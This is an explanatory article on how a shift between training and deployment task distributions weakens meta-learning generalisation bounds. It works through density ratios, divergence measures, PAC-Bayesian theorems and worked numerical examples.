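# Shift between training tasks and deployment tasks: how the density ratio weakens generalisation guarantees

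## Tasks, task distributions and generalisation guarantees

Task-distribution shift is a difference between the mix of learning problems a system was trained on and the mix it is used on. It is studied in statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that bounds how badly a trained model can do on data outside its training set. The standard bounds assume that the training cases and the later cases come from the same probability distribution. If they don't, a weaker bound may still hold. How much weaker often depends on the density ratio, which is how many times more likely a problem is under one distribution than under the other. Many of these bounds include the logarithm of this ratio as an extra term.

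Jose, Simeone and Durisi (2020), in *Transfer Meta-Learning*, give the example of a personalised health application. Its developers train it on data from one population and release it in another, where people's health profiles differ. Suppose the application forecasts blood sugar. No single forecasting rule suits everybody, so it fits a separate model to each user from that user's own readings. A new user has only a few readings, so the fit must also rely on what earlier users had in common. If the earlier users were mostly young and the new ones are mostly old, those shared patterns may fit the new users poorly.

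### Two levels of sampling

Each user of the application is a task, meaning one learning problem with its own data distribution. Users are drawn from the task distribution P, and each user's readings are then drawn from that user's own distribution. The training data consist of m readings from each of n users. The release population has its own task distribution, Q. *A Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Meta-Learning Generalization* (2025) credits Baxter (2000) with formally introducing the idea of a task distribution, under the name "task environment".

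The base learner solves one task by taking a user's m readings and returning a model for that user. The meta-learner takes all n data sets and returns a setting u for the base learner, which stays the same for every later user. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of the Impact of Task Similarity on Meta-Learning* (Jose and Simeone, 2021) mentions two typical choices of u, which are the values from which the base learner starts training and the learning rate, or the size of each training step. The meta-learner receives only the data, without a description of the tasks or the distribution P.

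Learning from many tasks together is useful when each task has little data but the tasks combined have a lot. Zakerinia and Lampert (2025), in *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes*, give healthcare and personalised internet services as examples. They also make the usual assumption that observed and future tasks are independent draws from the same distribution.

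Jose and colleagues show that their set-up includes conventional transfer learning, where someone trains a model on one problem and uses it on another, as a special case. In this case, P puts all its probability on one task and Q puts all of its probability on a different one. The base learner ignores the new data and returns u, so u is itself the model. With a single task on each side, the ratio of task probabilities is zero or infinite and carries no useful information. The comparison must therefore be between the two tasks' data, which may still overlap a great deal.

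### What a guarantee promises

The application's loss on each user is a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of forecasts that miss by more than a set margin. R_P(u) is the expected loss on a new user from P when the base learner works with setting u. The expectation averages over users, the readings the base learner learns from, and the later readings the developers score it on. Nobody can compute R_P(u) because P is unknown, but the developers can compute r(u), the average loss over the n training users. The generalisation gap is R_P(u) − r(u).

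The gap arises because the n users are only a sample of the population and each user's m readings are only a sample of the readings that user could produce. Jose and colleagues call the resulting gaps the environment-level gap and the within-task gap, and bound them separately. If there are readings to spare, a simpler method is to hold some back from the base learner and compute r(u) on those alone. Each user then contributes one number between 0 and 1 whose expectation is exactly R_P(u), so a theorem about n independent observations applies with users as the observations.

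A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee limits the gap with probability at least 1−δ over the random recruitment of users. If the developers repeatedly recruited n users, in the long run at most a fraction δ of the samples would be unrepresentative enough for the limit to fail. This probability does not describe the next user, and neither does R_P(u), which is a population average. Jose and Simeone stress that even unlimited training data would not make the training loss an accurate estimate for one particular new task. R_P(u) also counts users equally, so a person with ten readings weighs as much as a person with ten thousand. Zakerinia and Lampert call this the task-centric view and contrast it with a sample-centric one, which weights tasks by how much data they supply.

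PAC-Bayesian bounds extend the promise to a randomised choice of u. Before seeing any data, the developers fix a prior π0, a probability distribution over the possible settings. Training then produces a posterior π, which may depend on the data in any way. Let R_P(π) and r(π) be the averages of R_P(u) and r(u) when u comes from π. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, proves a simple bound for n independent observations, essentially due to Olivier Catoni. With tasks as the observations and a loss in [0,1], it reads as follows. For any λ > 0 chosen in advance, with probability at least 1−δ, every π satisfies

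R_P(π) ≤ r(π) + λ/(8n) + [KL(π‖π0) + log(1/δ)] / λ.

KL(π‖π0) is the KL divergence, which measures how far training has moved the posterior π from the prior π0. It is zero if training changes nothing, and large if π concentrates on settings to which π0 gave low probability. The term log(1/δ) grows as the required confidence increases. The number λ controls the trade-off between the last two terms of the bound, and a λ of order √n makes both shrink like 1/√n.

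In an invented example with 1,000 training users, KL(π‖π0) = 5, δ = 0.05 and λ = 250, the terms after r(π) add up to 0.063, so a training loss of 0.10 comes with a guarantee of about 0.163. With 50 users and λ = 56, those terms add up to 0.28. Zakerinia and Lampert quote a classic bound by David McAllester that needs no λ. Its margin is √([KL(π‖π0) + log(1/δ) + (5/2) log n + 8] / (2n − 1)), which is 0.129 in the 1,000-user example.

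Such a bound can be true but too loose to be useful. Alquier considers a small neural network with 100 hidden units, weights of −1 or +1 only, and 10,000 training images of 10,000 pixels each. There are 2^1,000,100 such networks. Even if one of them makes no training errors, the bound for a finite set of predictors limits its error rate only to √(log(2^1,000,100 / 0.05) / 20,000), or about 5.9. (The tutorial prints 13.58, but the formula gives the smaller figure.) No error rate exceeds 1, so the bound is vacuous. Alquier reports that Dziugaite and Roy obtained tighter bounds in 2017, between 0.16 and 0.22, for deep networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The actual error was around 0.03. A guarantee may thus be quite loose even before any shift occurs.

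### Measuring the difference between P and Q

Suppose there are only two tasks, A and B, because there are two kinds of users and all users of the same kind have the same data distribution. In training, P gives A probability 0.8 and B probability 0.2. At deployment, Q gives each task probability 0.5.

The density ratio P/Q is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for task A and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for task B. The inverse ratio, Q/P, is 0.625 for A and 2.5 for B. When tasks vary continuously, probability densities replace probabilities. The direction of the ratio matters because some bounds use P/Q, while the usual methods of reweighting data use Q/P.

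The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P/Q) over tasks from P. Here it is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4, or 0.193. Swapping P and Q gives KL(Q‖P) = 0.223, so the KL divergence is not a distance in the usual sense. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the distributions are the same. The same formula applies to π and π0, or to the data of two users. Jose and Simeone work out a toy case in which each user has a mean value and the user's m readings are normally distributed around it. The average KL divergence between two random users' data sets is then m times the variance between users, divided by the variance within a user, so two users become easier to tell apart as the number of readings grows.

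The chi-squared divergence χ²(Q‖P) is the variance of Q/P over tasks drawn from P. The ratio has mean 1 under P, so the example gives 0.8 × (0.625 − 1)² + 0.2 × (2.5 − 1)² = 0.563. Squaring makes this measure sensitive to tasks that are rare in training but common at deployment.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event, so it never exceeds 1. In the example, the event "the user is of kind A" has probability 0.8 under P and 0.5 under Q, and no other event has a larger difference, so the distance is 0.3. *Generic Analysis of Domain Adaptation by Divergence Notions* (Feng and Tian, 2024) presents a bound by Ben-David and colleagues that uses this distance for a classifier with one source and one target. The target error is at most the sum of the source error, the total variation distance between the two input distributions,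 and a term for any disagreement between the two labelling rules.

These measures can rank the same two shifts differently. The table adds two more cases to the example. In one, a rare task becomes ten times as common. In the other, a third task, C, appears only at deployment.

| Change | P | Q | KL(P‖Q) | KL(Q‖P) | χ²(Q‖P) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of A and B evens out | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.223 | 0.563 | 0.30 |
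| Rare task B grows tenfold | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.071 | 0.144 | 0.818 | 0.09 |
| New task C appears | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.295 | infinite | infinite | 0.30 |

The shift that makes a rare task more common is smaller than the shift that evens out the task mix when measured by total variation or by KL divergence in either direction, but larger when measured by chi-squared divergence.

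The infinities in the last row arise because Q is not absolutely continuous with respect to P. One distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to another if every task possible under the first is also possible under the second. Task C is possible under Q but impossible under P, so every quantity that divides by P(C) is infinite. P is still absolutely continuous with respect to Q in that row, since Q gives positive probability to every task that P does, and the PAC-Bayesian bound of Jose and colleagues requires only this direction. Their condition therefore allows deployment to include kinds of user that could never have appeared in training, which is probably the case that would worry a practitioner most.

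### Where the proof uses P

Alquier's short proof of the simple bound shows how the guarantee depends on the source distribution P. For a fixed setting u, the n training users contribute n independent losses between 0 and 1, each with expectation R_P(u) because the users come from P. By Hoeffding's inequality, the expectation of exp(λ[R_P(u) − r(u)]) is at most exp(λ²/(8n)), which limits how far the average loss r(u) is likely to fall below R_P(u).

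A bounded loss is convenient here, but it is enough for the loss to be sub-Gaussian, which means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Precisely, a random variable X with mean μ is σ²-sub-Gaussian if the expectation of exp(t(X − μ)) is at most exp(t²σ²/2) for every real t. A loss in [a,b] satisfies this with σ² = (b−a)²/4, so a loss in [0,1] has σ² = 1/4. Averaging n independent losses divides σ² by n, which gives the 8n in the bound.

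The proof next averages over settings u drawn from the prior π0, which is valid because the developers fixed π0 before they recruited anyone. It then applies a change of measure, which rewrites an average under one distribution in terms of another. For any bounded function h of the setting, the average of h under π is at most KL(π‖π0) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(h) under π0. Taking h(u) = λ[R_P(u) − r(u)] extends the argument to whatever posterior π the training produced, with KL(π‖π0) as an added term. The same technique, applied to tasks instead of settings, produces the log density ratio in bounds that allow for shift. Finally, the proof uses Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity rarely exceeds its mean many times over, to turn the statement about expectations into one that holds with probability 1−δ, which adds the log(1/δ) term.

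When the application is deployed to users whose tasks come from Q, the training loss, prior, posterior and δ on the right-hand side of the bound do not change, so the certificate of 0.163 for R_P(π) remains valid. However, the new users' average loss is R_Q(π). The assumption that deployment tasks come from P is needed only to interpret R_P(π) as the users' average loss.

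## How the log density ratio enters the guarantee

To bound R_Q(π) with data from P, Jose and colleagues start from an inequality that would hold if the training users had come from Q. They then use the log density ratio to correct for the users having come from P. The formulas below follow the final version, published in *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory* in January 2022, which differs slightly from the 2020 preprint.

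### From target tasks to source tasks

Suppose for now that all n training users come from P. The training loss r(u) is a little too low, because it is computed on the same readings the base learner was fitted to. Let r*(u) be the average loss that the same n fitted models would have on unlimited fresh readings from the same n users. The shift affects only the step from r*(u) to R_Q(u).

Fix a setting u and imagine that the training users came from Q. Then r*(u) would be an average of n independent losses, each with expectation R_Q(u). If one user's loss is σ²-sub-Gaussian under Q, every real λ satisfies

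E_Q exp( λ[R_Q(u) − r*(u)] − λ²σ²/(2n) ) ≤ 1.

For a loss in [0,1] the last term is λ²/(8n), as in Alquier's proof. Nothing so far involves P.

The next step rewrites the average under Q as an average under P. For any function f of a task T,

E_Q[f(T)] = E_P[f(T) · Q(T)/P(T)] = E_P[f(T) · exp(−log(P(T)/Q(T)))].

In the two-task example, where P is 80/20 and Q is 50/50, this counts each user of the common kind 0.625 times and each user of the rare kind 2.5 times. With n independent users the weights multiply, so their logarithms add up. Write S for the sum of log(P(T)/Q(T)) over the n training users. The inequality becomes

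E_P exp( λ[R_Q(u) − r*(u)] − λ²σ²/(2n) − S ) ≤ 1.

The average is now over the users the developers recruited, and this change adds −S to the exponent, where S is the log density ratio.

A user's loss also depends on that user's readings, but S contains only task probabilities. A given user produces readings in the same way whichever population they were recruited from, so the probability of the readings appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the density ratio and cancels.

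The published theorem assumes that the same tasks are possible under P and Q, but the proof needs only the weaker condition from the preprint by Jose and colleagues, that every task possible under P is also possible under Q. If Q includes a task that P excludes, the average under P leaves out some positive terms, which only makes the left-hand side smaller. But if even one training user could not occur at deployment, S is infinite.

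### From one setting to whatever training produces

The remaining steps resemble the proof without shift. Average the inequality over settings u from the prior π0, and apply Markov's inequality. With probability at least 1−γ over the recruitment of users, the average of the exponential under π0 is then at most 1/γ. A second change of measure, from π0 to the posterior π, adds KL(π‖π0). Taking logarithms and dividing by a positive λ gives

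R_Q(π) ≤ r*(π) + λσ²/(2n) + [S + KL(π‖π0) + log(1/γ)] / λ.

Apart from the use of r*, the only difference from the bound without shift is S.

Applying Markov's inequality before the change to π, while the average is still over π0, makes the bound valid for every posterior at once. Jose and colleagues first present the proof with these two steps reversed, then point out in an appendix that this version covers only one learner, fixed in advance. The developers need the bound that holds for every posterior if they want to pick π by minimising it.

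λ can also no longer be of order √n, because S is a sum over n users and S/λ would then grow like √n. The earlier certificate was 0.163, with n = 1,000 and λ = 250. If 80% of the users are of the common kind, S is about 193, and S/λ adds 0.77 to the bound. Raising λ to about 1,270, which is close to the best choice here, lowers the total to about 0.42, but the λ/(8n) term alone is then 0.16. As n grows, λ must grow in proportion to n to keep S/λ bounded, so λ/(8n) stops shrinking.

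### The PAC-Bayesian theorem

The best λ depends on S and on KL(π‖π0), which nobody knows before training. The preprint inserts the best value anyway, which the proof does not allow, since λ has to be fixed before the data arrive. The published version avoids λ by starting from a different property of sub-Gaussian averages. If the users came from Q, the expectation of exp((n−1)[r*(u) − R_Q(u)]²/(2σ²)) would be at most √n. The same two changes of measure then lead to Theorem 4.1. With only source users, it says that with probability at least 1−δ, every π satisfies

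|R_Q(π) − r(π)| ≤ √( (2σ²/(n−1)) · [S + KL(π‖π0) + log(2√n/δ)] ) + W.

The square root is the environment-level term, and W accounts for the within-task gap between r and r*. Removing λ loosens the bound only slightly, by replacing n with n−1 and adding log √n.

W is an average over the training users. For user i it contains

√( (2σᵢ²/(m−1)) · [KL(π‖π0) + Kᵢ + log(2n√m/δ)] ),

where σᵢ² is the sub-Gaussian constant for that user's readings. Kᵢ measures how far the base learner moves from a prior of its own when it sees the user's data. No density ratio appears here, because W compares each training user's measured loss with the same user's true loss.

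W can nonetheless be the larger part of the bound. With 100 users, ten readings per user, KL(π‖π0) = 5, δ = 0.05 and a loss in [0,1], W is at least 0.90, even if the base learner ignores its data and Kᵢ is zero. With 1,000 readings per user, the minimum falls to 0.09. Developers who evaluate on held-back readings avoid W, because the held-back loss can replace r* in the derivation, and the margin is then only the environment-level term.

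Jose and colleagues also prove a single-draw version, for developers who draw one setting u from π and release it. It replaces KL(π‖π0) with log(π(u)/π0(u)), and its failure probability δ covers the draw of u as well as the data. S enters in the same way, so drawing once does not change the effect of the shift.

### Why more source tasks do not remove the shift term

S is a sum of n independent terms, and each has expectation KL(P‖Q) under P. By the law of large numbers S is close to n·KL(P‖Q) when n is large. Dividing by n−1 cancels the n, and the environment-level term approaches

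√(2σ² · KL(P‖Q)),

which is √(KL(P‖Q)/2) for a loss in [0,1]. The other two terms inside the root shrink to zero. This limit is a floor that no amount of source data can lower.

To see how high the floor is, call the common kind of user easy and the rare kind hard. Suppose the trained system is wrong on 1% of an easy user's cases and 21% of a hard user's. Keep KL(π‖π0) = 5 and δ = 0.05. KL(P‖Q) is 0.193, as before. If exactly 80% of the training users are easy, the environment-level term takes these values:

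| Training users | Term without shift | Term with shift |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| Limit as n grows | 0 | 0.31 |

Increasing the number of users from 100 to 10,000 shrinks the term to about a ninth of its size when there is no shift, but only to four fifths when there is.

The true error rises from 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5% on the source population to 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 21% = 11% on the target, much less than the floor suggests. With 10,000 users, the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most about 36%, even if W is zero.

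Any valid bound must have a floor, because increasing n makes the estimate of the average loss under P more precise but doesn't change the difference between R_P(π) and R_Q(π). Here the bound must allow for a difference of 6 percentage points.

The other 25 points arise because S depends on how the task mix changed but not on how the loss differs between tasks. The bound for a given KL divergence must therefore also cover a system that is never wrong on easy users and always wrong on hard ones. That system's error would rise from 20% to 50%, which is 30 points and nearly the whole floor. In the example, the error on the two kinds of user differs by 20 points instead of 100, so the rise is a fifth as large. A developer who knew the error on each kind of user could calculate the new average directly, but the theorem does not use that information.

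S also varies by chance in small samples. The environment-level term is 0.34 if 75 of 100 recruits are easy and 0.43 if 85 are. The bound is smaller when the sample happens to resemble the target population.

### When some training tasks come from the target

Theorem 4.1 also covers training sets that already include some target users. Let β be the share of the n training users who come from P. The training loss becomes α times the average over source users plus 1−α times the average over target users, for a weight α that the developers choose. S now runs over the βn source users only, and the environment-level term is

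√( (2σ²/(n−1)) · [α²/β + (1−α)²/(1−β)] · [S + KL(π‖π0) + log(2√n/δ)] ).

For large n, S is close to βn·KL(P‖Q), so the part of the expression under the root that comes from the shift approaches

2σ² · KL(P‖Q) · [α² + (1−α)²β/(1−β)].

This is smallest at α = β, where the bracket equals β. Considering only the shift, it is therefore best to weight every user equally. With half the users from each population, the floor in the example drops from 0.31 to 0.22.

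At α = 0, the training loss excludes the source users, so it is an ordinary average over target users and there is no shift to correct. Oddly, the bracket still equals β/(1−β). The floor is 0.31 when β = 0.5, the same as with no target users, and rises to 0.62 when β = 0.8.

The floor at α = 0 comes from how the proof changes measure and is not evidence about the learning problem. The proof starts from one exponential inequality for the weighted average over all n users, then moves all βn source users from Q to P together. The expectation therefore includes the density ratio of every source user, even those whose losses have weight zero.

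Using separate inequalities for the source and target averages, with δ split between them, would avoid this problem. The source margin would have weight α and the target margin weight 1−α, leaving a floor of α√(2σ² · KL(P‖Q)), which is zero at α = 0. In the example, the floor at α = β = 0.5 is 0.16, compared with 0.22 from Theorem 4.1. The section on reweighting discusses whether adding target tasks is a practical remedy for shift.

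### The average-case theorem

Jose and colleagues do bound the two groups separately in their other main result, Theorem 3.1. It limits the average gap over repeated recruitment and training, so it has no δ and makes no promise about one particular training run. Write Z for a user's whole data set of m readings, and P_Z and Q_Z for its distribution when the user comes from P or Q. The size of the average gap is at most the sum of three parts:

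- α times the average, over source users, of √(2σ²[KL(P_Z‖Q_Z) + I(u; Zᵢ)]);
- 1−α times the average, over target users, of √(2σ² · I(u; Zᵢ));
- a within-task part for a new target user, which contains no divergence between P and Q.

I(u; Zᵢ) is the mutual information between the learned setting and user i's data. It measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and is zero if they are independent. With many users, a well-designed meta-learner depends little on any one user's data, so the mutual information should fall towards zero. The first part then approaches α√(2σ² · KL(P_Z‖Q_Z)), which is zero when α = 0.

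The derivation again changes measure twice. It begins with a target data set and an independent setting u. Replacing Q_Z with P_Z introduces log(P_Z/Q_Z), and replacing independence with the actual dependence between data and setting introduces a term whose average is I(u; Zᵢ). The proof then needs only averages, so it uses Jensen's inequality instead of Markov's, which moves the expectation inside the exponential and turns the logarithms into their averages, KL(P_Z‖Q_Z) and I(u; Zᵢ). Neither average depends on the particular sample, so λ can be optimised here.

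The two theorems measure the shift differently because they split the gap at different points. Theorem 3.1 compares the training loss on source users with the training loss that target users would produce. The training loss is a function of the data set alone, so the proof doesn't depend on which task generated the data. Theorem 4.1 splits the gap at r*, the training users' true loss. Two users could by chance produce identical readings and still have different true losses, so r* depends on the tasks themselves. The change of measure must therefore cover tasks and data together, and their joint ratio reduces to P(T)/Q(T).

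KL(P_Z‖Q_Z) is at most KL(P‖Q). The joint distributions of task and data have divergence KL(P‖Q), because the distribution of readings given the task is the same in both and cancels from the density ratio. Discarding the task cannot make the two populations easier to tell apart. If one reading depends only weakly on the kind of user who produced it, the data from two very different populations look much alike. As m grows, users can be identified more accurately from their data, and the two divergences approach each other. The shift can still do harm when m is small, because more of the total gap is then in the within-task part, which averages over target users.

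Liu (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, also describes such a mismatch term as a bias that persists at any sample size, and extends the analysis to agents that learn by trial and error.

A small gap means that the training loss is a reliable estimate, but the learned setting may still be a poor one. Jose and colleagues therefore also bound the excess risk, the difference between the target loss of the learned setting and that of the best possible setting, for the learner that minimises the weighted training loss. The shift now enters twice, because the training loss may be inaccurate for both settings, and the floor doubles to 2α√(2σ² · KL(P_Z‖Q_Z)).

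### A learning rule that ignores the ratio

If a bound holds for every posterior, developers can train by minimising it. Jose and colleagues loosen Theorem 4.1 into a sum without square roots and propose the posterior that minimises the sum, a method they call information meta-risk minimisation (IMRM). The simpler alternative, empirical meta-risk minimisation (EMRM), picks the single setting with the lowest weighted training loss. IMRM instead gives each setting a probability proportional to

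π0(u) · exp( −(nm/(n+m)) · L(u) ),

where L(u) is the weighted training loss plus a penalty for how far the base learner moves from its own prior. With few users or few readings, the posterior stays close to π0. As n and m grow together, IMRM turns into EMRM.

The density ratio does not appear in this rule because the shift contributes S/n to the loosened bound, which does not depend on π and so does not affect which posterior is best. IMRM guards against overfitting to a small sample of users, but it does not steer the learner towards settings that suit the target population beyond what the weight α already does.

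The loosened bound also gives a weak guarantee. For a loss in [0,1] and source users only, it contains two constants of about 1/8, one for the environment level and one for the within-task level, so it exceeds the training loss by at least 0.25 even with unlimited data and no shift.

### The coin-bias experiment

Jose and colleagues test their results on simulated coins. Each task is a coin with its own probability τ of landing heads. The source and target populations are two beta distributions, a standard family on the interval from 0 to 1. The base learner is given m flips of a new coin and predicts the next one, with squared error as the loss. It draws its prediction at random around 0.55 times the observed share of heads plus 0.45 times u. The meta-learner chooses only u, the number towards which every estimate is pulled.

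One simulation fixes the target population at Beta(4, 5), whose average coin lands heads 44% of the time, and varies the source population's average. It uses ten coins with five flips each, and α = β = 0.6. For both EMRM and IMRM, the average gap is small when the two populations are similar and grows with the KL divergence between their data sets. The bound from Theorem 3.1 follows the same pattern.

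Another simulation fixes the source at Beta(1.5, 7.5), whose average coin lands heads 17% of the time, and sets α = β = 0.48 while the numbers of coins and flips grow together. IMRM has a lower target loss than EMRM when there is little data, and the advantage fades as the data grow. The gap levels off above zero for both methods, as the theory predicts. For EMRM, the limit calculated from the paper's formulas is about 0.057.

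That figure allows a check on the size of the floors, which the paper does not report. KL(P‖Q) between these two populations of coins is about 2.33. The divergence between data sets is about 0.17 with one flip per coin and 0.65 with five, and it rises towards 2.33 as the number of flips grows. With σ² = 1/4, the floor from Theorem 3.1 in the limit is 0.48 × √(2.33/2), or about 0.52, and the floor from Theorem 4.1 is √(0.48 × 2.33/2), or about 0.75. These are nine and thirteen times the actual gap. Both also exceed 0.25, the squared error of always guessing one half, which requires no training.

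The bounds are more useful for comparing choices than for certifying a loss, because a bound can be much too high everywhere and still be lowest near the best choice. In a third simulation, with 23 coins, 15 flips each and β = 0.4, Jose and colleagues vary the weight α. The excess risk is generally lowest when α gives some weight to both source and target data. The excess-risk bound for EMRM has its minimum at nearly the same α as the measured excess risk.

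In a final simulation, the single-draw bound and the measured gap both fall as the number of coins grows. No simulation plots the PAC-Bayesian bound of Theorem 4.1 against a measured gap, so the experiment supports that theorem only indirectly, through the performance of IMRM.

The evidence is also narrow. Every task is a single unknown probability, the meta-learner chooses a single number, and all the data are synthetic. The paper lists larger experiments, with both linear and non-linear base learners, as future work. Both populations are known exactly in the simulations, so the divergence can be calculated, but developers of a health application would have to estimate it from data.

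## How small a shift must be under each measure

For a loss between 0 and 1, the floor in Theorem 4.1 of Jose and colleagues is √(KL(P‖Q)/2). Developers who can accept a rise in loss of at most ε therefore need KL(P‖Q) to be at most 2ε². A permitted rise of 0.10 allows a divergence of 0.02, and a rise of 0.05 allows only 0.005. The divergence in the two-task example was 0.193, nearly 40 times the 0.005 limit. When the divergence reaches 2, the floor is 1 and the bound is vacuous, even for a system that made no errors in training. These limits account only for the shift, and the bound also includes terms for the finite sample of users.

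### What a divergence of 0.005 looks like

Suppose one number, such as average blood sugar, describes each user and is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both populations. If the means differ by d, the KL divergence is d²/2 in either direction. Limiting the divergence to 0.005 then allows the mean to move by at most a tenth of a standard deviation.

The limit on each feature's shift tightens quickly as features are added, because the divergences of independent features add up, as *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) shows. If 400 independent features each move by a tenth of a standard deviation, the total divergence is 2 and the bound is vacuous. The bound is too pessimistic in this case, since the total variation distance between the two populations is 0.68, so the average of a loss between 0 and 1 can rise by at most 0.68. To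 keep the total divergence at 0.005, each feature could move by only 0.005 standard deviations.

*A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber bound for large divergences. It limits the rise in error to √(1 − exp(−KL)), which stays below 1 for any finite divergence. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), it becomes tighter than Pinsker's bound at a divergence of about 1.594. At that point it already permits a rise of 0.89, so it is rarely useful for certifying a system.

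The limit of 2ε² cannot be relaxed much for a system that is wrong about half the time. Canonne compares a fair coin with one that lands heads with probability 0.5 + ε. If heads stands for an error and ε = 0.05, the error rates are 50% and 55%, and the divergence is 0.00503, just above the limit of 0.005. A system with a lower source loss can tolerate a larger shift, but Pinsker's inequality gives the same limit whatever the source loss.

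Other theorems allow less shift. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (Wang and Mao, 2024) gives a bound for a learner with labelled source data and unlabelled target data. The shift adds √(2·KL) to the bound, so keeping this term to 0.05 requires a divergence of at most 0.00125. This divergence counts only differences that affect how often the learner's candidate predictors disagree, so it may be much smaller than the full KL divergence. Another term accounts for the possibility that no single predictor works well on both populations.

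### Which way the ratio runs

KL(P‖Q) averages over source tasks, and KL(Q‖P) averages over target tasks. The choice between them matters most when one population contains tasks that the other lacks.

Suppose 5% of the application's new users have a form of diabetes that no training user had, and the other 95% resemble the training population. Every kind of training user is slightly rarer at deployment, with P/Q = 1/0.95, so KL(P‖Q) = log(1/0.95) = 0.051. This average is taken over training users, so it leaves out the new form of diabetes. The bound allows the loss to rise by 0.16, but the loss could rise by at most 0.05 even if the application failed on every user with the new form. Developers who insisted on a divergence of at most 0.005 would have to reject any release where more than 0.5% of users had the new form, which is ten times stricter than necessary to keep the rise within 0.05.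 Measures based on Q/P are all infinite here, as they were for task C earlier.

Suppose the developers train the application on all adults but release it only to the oldest tenth. Nine tenths of the training population cannot occur at deployment, so KL(P‖Q) is infinite and Theorem 4.1 in practice gives no guarantee. Yet the training data covered every kind of user the application will serve, and Q/P is 10 for the oldest tenth and 0 for everyone else. If the average loss over all adults is 0.005, the average loss over the oldest tenth is at most 0.05.

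A bound based on P/Q can therefore remain finite when deployment adds tasks, and a bound based on Q/P can remain finite when deployment drops tasks. If deployment adds some tasks and drops others, KL divergence is infinite in both directions. Sanz-Alonso (2016) argues in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* that asymmetric measures suit reweighting data from one distribution to represent another. Reweighting is asymmetric because the source must cover everything the target can produce and should preferably have heavier tails.

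### Four inequalities from source loss to target loss

Let ℓ(T) be the expected loss on task T, p its average over source tasks, and q its average over target tasks. For a system trained as in the earlier sections, p is R_P(π) and q is R_Q(π). Each of the four inequalities below bounds q in terms of p and one measure of the shift.

**Pinsker's inequality** gives q ≤ p + √(KL(P‖Q)/2). For given populations, q − p is largest if the loss is 1 on the tasks that Q makes more likely and 0 on all others. The difference then equals the total variation distance, so it remains to bound that distance. Take any event with probability a under P and b under Q, and let kl(a‖b) be the KL divergence between two coins with those probabilities of heads:

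kl(a‖b) = a log(a/b) + (1−a) log((1−a)/(1−b)).

Canonne writes this as the integral of (x−a)/(x(1−x)) from a to b. Since x(1−x) is at most 1/4, the integral is at least 2(b−a)². Reducing each task to a yes-or-no answer discards information, which cannot increase a KL divergence, so 2(b−a)² ≤ KL(P‖Q). The argument also works with P and Q swapped, so developers can use whichever KL divergence is smaller.

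**The KL inverse** bounds q by the largest value that satisfies kl(q‖p) ≤ B, where B is an upper limit on KL(Q‖P). To prove this, we toss a coin for each task, with probability ℓ(T) of heads. The coin lands heads with probability p over source tasks and q over target tasks. The result carries less information than the task, so kl(q‖p) ≤ KL(Q‖P). *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020) uses this constraint to certify robots. The largest q has no explicit formula, but it is easy to compute numerically.

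The KL inverse is never looser than Pinsker's inequality, because it omits the step that replaces x(1−x) with 1/4. That step loosens the bound only slightly when p is near one half, but a great deal when p is small. At x = 0.001, 1/(x(1−x)) is about 1,000, and Pinsker's inequality replaces it with 4. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) makes the same point about small losses and gives closed-form bounds that keep some of the KL inverse's advantage.

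The coin argument also works for the KL divergence in the other direction, giving kl(p‖q) ≤ KL(P‖Q). If a system makes no source errors and 5% of its users in deployment are new, this bound limits q to exactly 0.05, while Pinsker's inequality limits it to 0.16.

**The chi-squared inequality** is q ≤ p + √(χ²(Q‖P) · p(1−p)). The ratio Q/P has mean 1 under P, so q − p is the average of (Q/P − 1)(ℓ − p) over source tasks. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most the square root of the product of χ²(Q‖P) and the variance of the loss across source tasks. For a loss between 0 and 1, that variance is at most p(1−p). Developers who know the actual variance can use it instead for a tighter bound.

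**The maximum-ratio inequality** is q ≤ p · max(Q/P), where p is the source loss and q is the target loss. The target loss is the average of (Q/P) · ℓ over source tasks, and replacing the ratio with its maximum cannot lower that average. *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios* (Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) presents this as the standard argument for transfer, then looks for guarantees that hold when the maximum is infinite. The paper states the inequality for squared error, but the proof works for any nonnegative loss, even an unbounded one.

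In the two-task example, p is 0.05 and the true q is 0.11. The upper bound on q is 0.36 from Pinsker's inequality, 0.25 from the KL inverse and 2.5 × 0.05 = 0.125 from the maximum ratio. The chi-squared inequality gives 0.21 with p(1−p) as the variance. But the variance of the loss between easy and hard users is only 0.0064, and using that instead gives 0.05 + √(0.5625 × 0.0064) = 0.11, the true value. The bound is exact because, with only two tasks, the loss is a linear function of the ratio, which makes the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality an equality.

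In practice, developers can often estimate the variance from the spread of the training users' losses on held-back readings. Noise in each user's measured loss adds to the spread, so the estimate is too high on average, which is safer than too low.

An upper bound on p, such as the earlier certificate of 0.163, is enough. If the developers know that no kind of user becomes more than 2.5 times as common, the target loss is at most 0.41. Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of 0.47. Both bounds hold with the certificate's original confidence, because the transfer step involves no further sampling.

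The inequalities also give limits on the shift that depend on the source loss. The table shows the largest shift for which each inequality guarantees that the loss rises by at most 0.05. The two KL columns use the KL inverse in the matching direction.

| Source loss | KL(P‖Q) | KL(Q‖P) | χ²(Q‖P) | Maximum of Q/P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 1.1 |
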